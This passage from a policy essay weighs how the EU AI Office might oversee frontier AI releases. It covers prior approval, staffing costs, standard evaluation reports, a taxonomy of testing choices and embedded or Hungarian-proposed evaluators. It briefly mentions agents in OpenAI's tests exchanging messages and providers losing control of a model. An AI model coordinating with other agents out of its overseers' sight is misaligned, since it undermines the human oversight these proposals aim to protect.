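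The evidence could come from the model's behaviour in tests, research into its internal workings, and how the company trained it. Wasil and colleagues add evidence about the company, such as its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. A signatory's Model Report already contains much of this.

The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear. The hypothetical developer's model scored 38%, and a reasonable person could put the adjusted score at 46% or 52%. Under the Code, the developer chooses the lower figure, explains why, and releases the model. Under the affirmative-safety proposal, the developer would have to convince the regulator that the model was below the tier. If the developer's reasons left the regulator in doubt about the margin, the model would stay off the market.

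Setting the thresholds is the main difficulty. A regulator that wanted to limit the annual probability of a major cyberattack to 1% would be no better than companies at deriving that probability from a test score. It might have to use capability thresholds instead, as companies do, but at least the thresholds would then be the same for every company.

A second problem is that testers can show much more easily that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, as OpenAI found with Astra. A regulator that demanded proof of absence might block nearly every advanced model, and one that accepted a reasonable estimate would again be arguing over margins. But that argument would take place before release, when the regulator's doubts could still affect the decision.

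### What prior approval would cost

The AI Office's safety unit has over 40 people, which may not be enough to approve releases. If ten companies each released four major models a year, and a team of five spent 25 working days on each, the reviews would take 5,000 person-days, or 25 full-time staff working 200 days a year. The unit could just about manage this, but it would have few people left to deal with incidents, guidance and formal cases.

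AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was gaining 38 people as enforcement began, although they also work on deepfakes and other matters beyond systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter wanted the safety unit to have 100 staff, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. They urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with its own headhunters, higher pay and a much faster process. The Office can also hire outside experts. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office in a consortium led by FAR.AI, which also includes GovAI and SaferAI.

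The drafters had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the compute threshold in July 2025. The chairs warned that there could be hundreds within a few years. Prior approval for all of them would be unworkable, so before requiring it, the Commission would have to raise the threshold or limit approval to the most capable models.

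If each of the ten companies also updated its model once a month, reviewing the updates at the same level would take another 75 people. Medicines authorities sort changes to an approved medicine by risk. A company can make the smallest changes first and report them later. For some others, it notifies the authority and may go ahead if it hears nothing within 30 days. Major changes need approval. For AI models, a new tool that lets a model act on live networks could count as major, and a correction to its grammar as minor. The company would have to classify each change itself, at least at first.

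Delay is the drawback companies would feel most, but a short wait might be tolerable. If OpenAI had filed a complete report on Astra on 7 August 2026, the day it announced that the model might be critical, a standstill of 25 working days would have ended on 11 September. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, so the standstill would have delayed the release by about a week. A longer investigation could cause a developer to lose its lead over competitors. It could also delay safety improvements, because customers would keep using an older model that may be easier to misuse.

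A compulsory wait also helps careful companies. Virkkunen said that companies spent too little time on testing, and she blamed fierce global competition. A company that adds a month of tests on its own falls behind its rivals, but it loses much less if they have to wait too.

That only works if the rivals are subject to the same rule. An EU authority can control only the EU market, so a company could sell its model in the United States while the Commission was reviewing it. Criminals could then use it from abroad against a European hospital, and Europeans would have the risk without the benefits. Large companies may still prefer one worldwide launch, which would extend the rule's effect beyond the EU, but they could also launch in Europe last.

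Prior approval makes the most sense for models whose parameters a company plans to publish, because the company cannot recall the copies. The limits of an EU rule are also clearest for these models, since anyone in Europe can download a model that a developer has published elsewhere. Some important developers of open models, such as Meta, have not signed the Code, so an approval rule would need a basis in the Act to bind them.

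Approval may also give a false sense of security. If the AI Office approved a model after five weeks and the model later helped someone attack a power grid, the company would cite the approval as evidence that it had not been negligent, and a court might agree. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, since the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but rarely for delaying a useful one.

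On balance, the burden of requiring approval for every release would outweigh the benefit. A narrower rule seems easier to defend. When a model first reaches a new risk tier, or when the company plans to publish the parameters, the company would wait about five weeks and could then release the model unless the Commission objected. In the invented case, the Office would then see the figures that raised its doubts before customers had the model, though its own full evaluation might still take longer. The drafters could add this wait to a revised Code, but companies could decline to sign it.

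Approving Frameworks would take the Office even less work. It would review perhaps ten documents a year, plus major revisions, and could object to a cyber tier of 80% before any model depended on it. This would provide the approval that Ayres and Braithwaite considered necessary. But the company would still apply the criteria itself, so approval would help less against poor tests or a margin chosen to fit the result.

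### Proposals that stop short of approval

GovAI's report of October 2026 contains nine recommendations on biological risk, and groups its priorities into five areas. It wants companies to:

- evaluate the risks of "trusted access", in which selected users get a version of the model with fewer restrictions;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse;
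- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with dangerous biological tasks.

The recommendation on trusted access responds to a change in how companies release models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave selected users access to cyber capabilities that the public could not use. A company that tests only the public version of a model learns little about what a vetted biologist, or someone who steals that biologist's password, could do with the restricted version.

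Linking thresholds to specific responses would limit the company's discretion the most. Under Measure 1.1, a Framework needs only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier. If the Framework instead stated that a model at a certain tier may be released only to vetted laboratories, the Office could quickly check whether a release complied. Companies would still choose both the threshold and the response. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations depend on further action by the Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code.

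Christoph makes a similar case for standard reporting across all risks. He wanted the Office to publish a template before August 2026 that would list the version tested, the evaluators' access, methods and statistics, and the known limitations. He also suggested a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete in six months, which would increase the supply of evaluators. He thought companies would benefit too, because regulators in other countries could use the same report. With a common format, the AI Office could see when one company had given its testers fewer tools than the others, even if the companies ran different tests.

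Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind the tests. The AI Office would list the steps in a model's life at which a company has to make a value judgement, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each company would then state its choice at each step and the principle behind it. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies regularly differ from the rest and ask them why. She wants the next revision of the Code to include this taxonomy. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

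The taxonomy would take little effort to use, and it would make it harder for developers to present a lax choice as a technical necessity. But companies might respond with standard phrases, as they often do when they have to explain themselves on a form. The Office could reduce that risk by asking for the figure under each alternative, so that the hypothetical developer would have to report 38%, 42% and 48% together. Whether companies would have to publish their answers is a separate question, because rivals could learn from them how a model was tested.

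Other proposals would put outsiders inside the laboratories. Amodei called for this in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary commitments. Martino Lena notes that a few days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but a company that can grant access as it likes can also withhold it. At the end of November, Amodei again urged developers to slow down and proposed several legislative measures, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

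Hungary wants to make independent evaluators mandatory. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the Hungarian government circulated a paper in October calling for evaluators vetted in advance and given security clearance by the authorities, and for national contact points in case a provider loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, which would help the Office check a company's evidence but would not delay a release.

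444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, gave more details of the plan on 1 December. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join during development and testing, carry out risk assessments, and slow or stop work on models it considered risky. He said companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

If embedded evaluators could only observe, the company would still make the release decision, though the evaluators would learn of a problem months before a Model Report arrived. For instance, they might have noticed that the agents in OpenAI's tests were exchanging messages. If Hungary's team had the power to stop work, it would amount to a gate. But the company would not need permission to continue, so the team would have to notice the danger and act in time.

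Such a power would need new legislation, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. It would also create a new risk to independence, since people who work in the same building for years tend to adopt their colleagues' view of what is normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear power plant. An EU team could rotate its members among laboratories, but companies would then worry about their secrets reaching competitors. The team would also have to recruit from the small group of specialists that the companies and the AI Office are already trying to hire.
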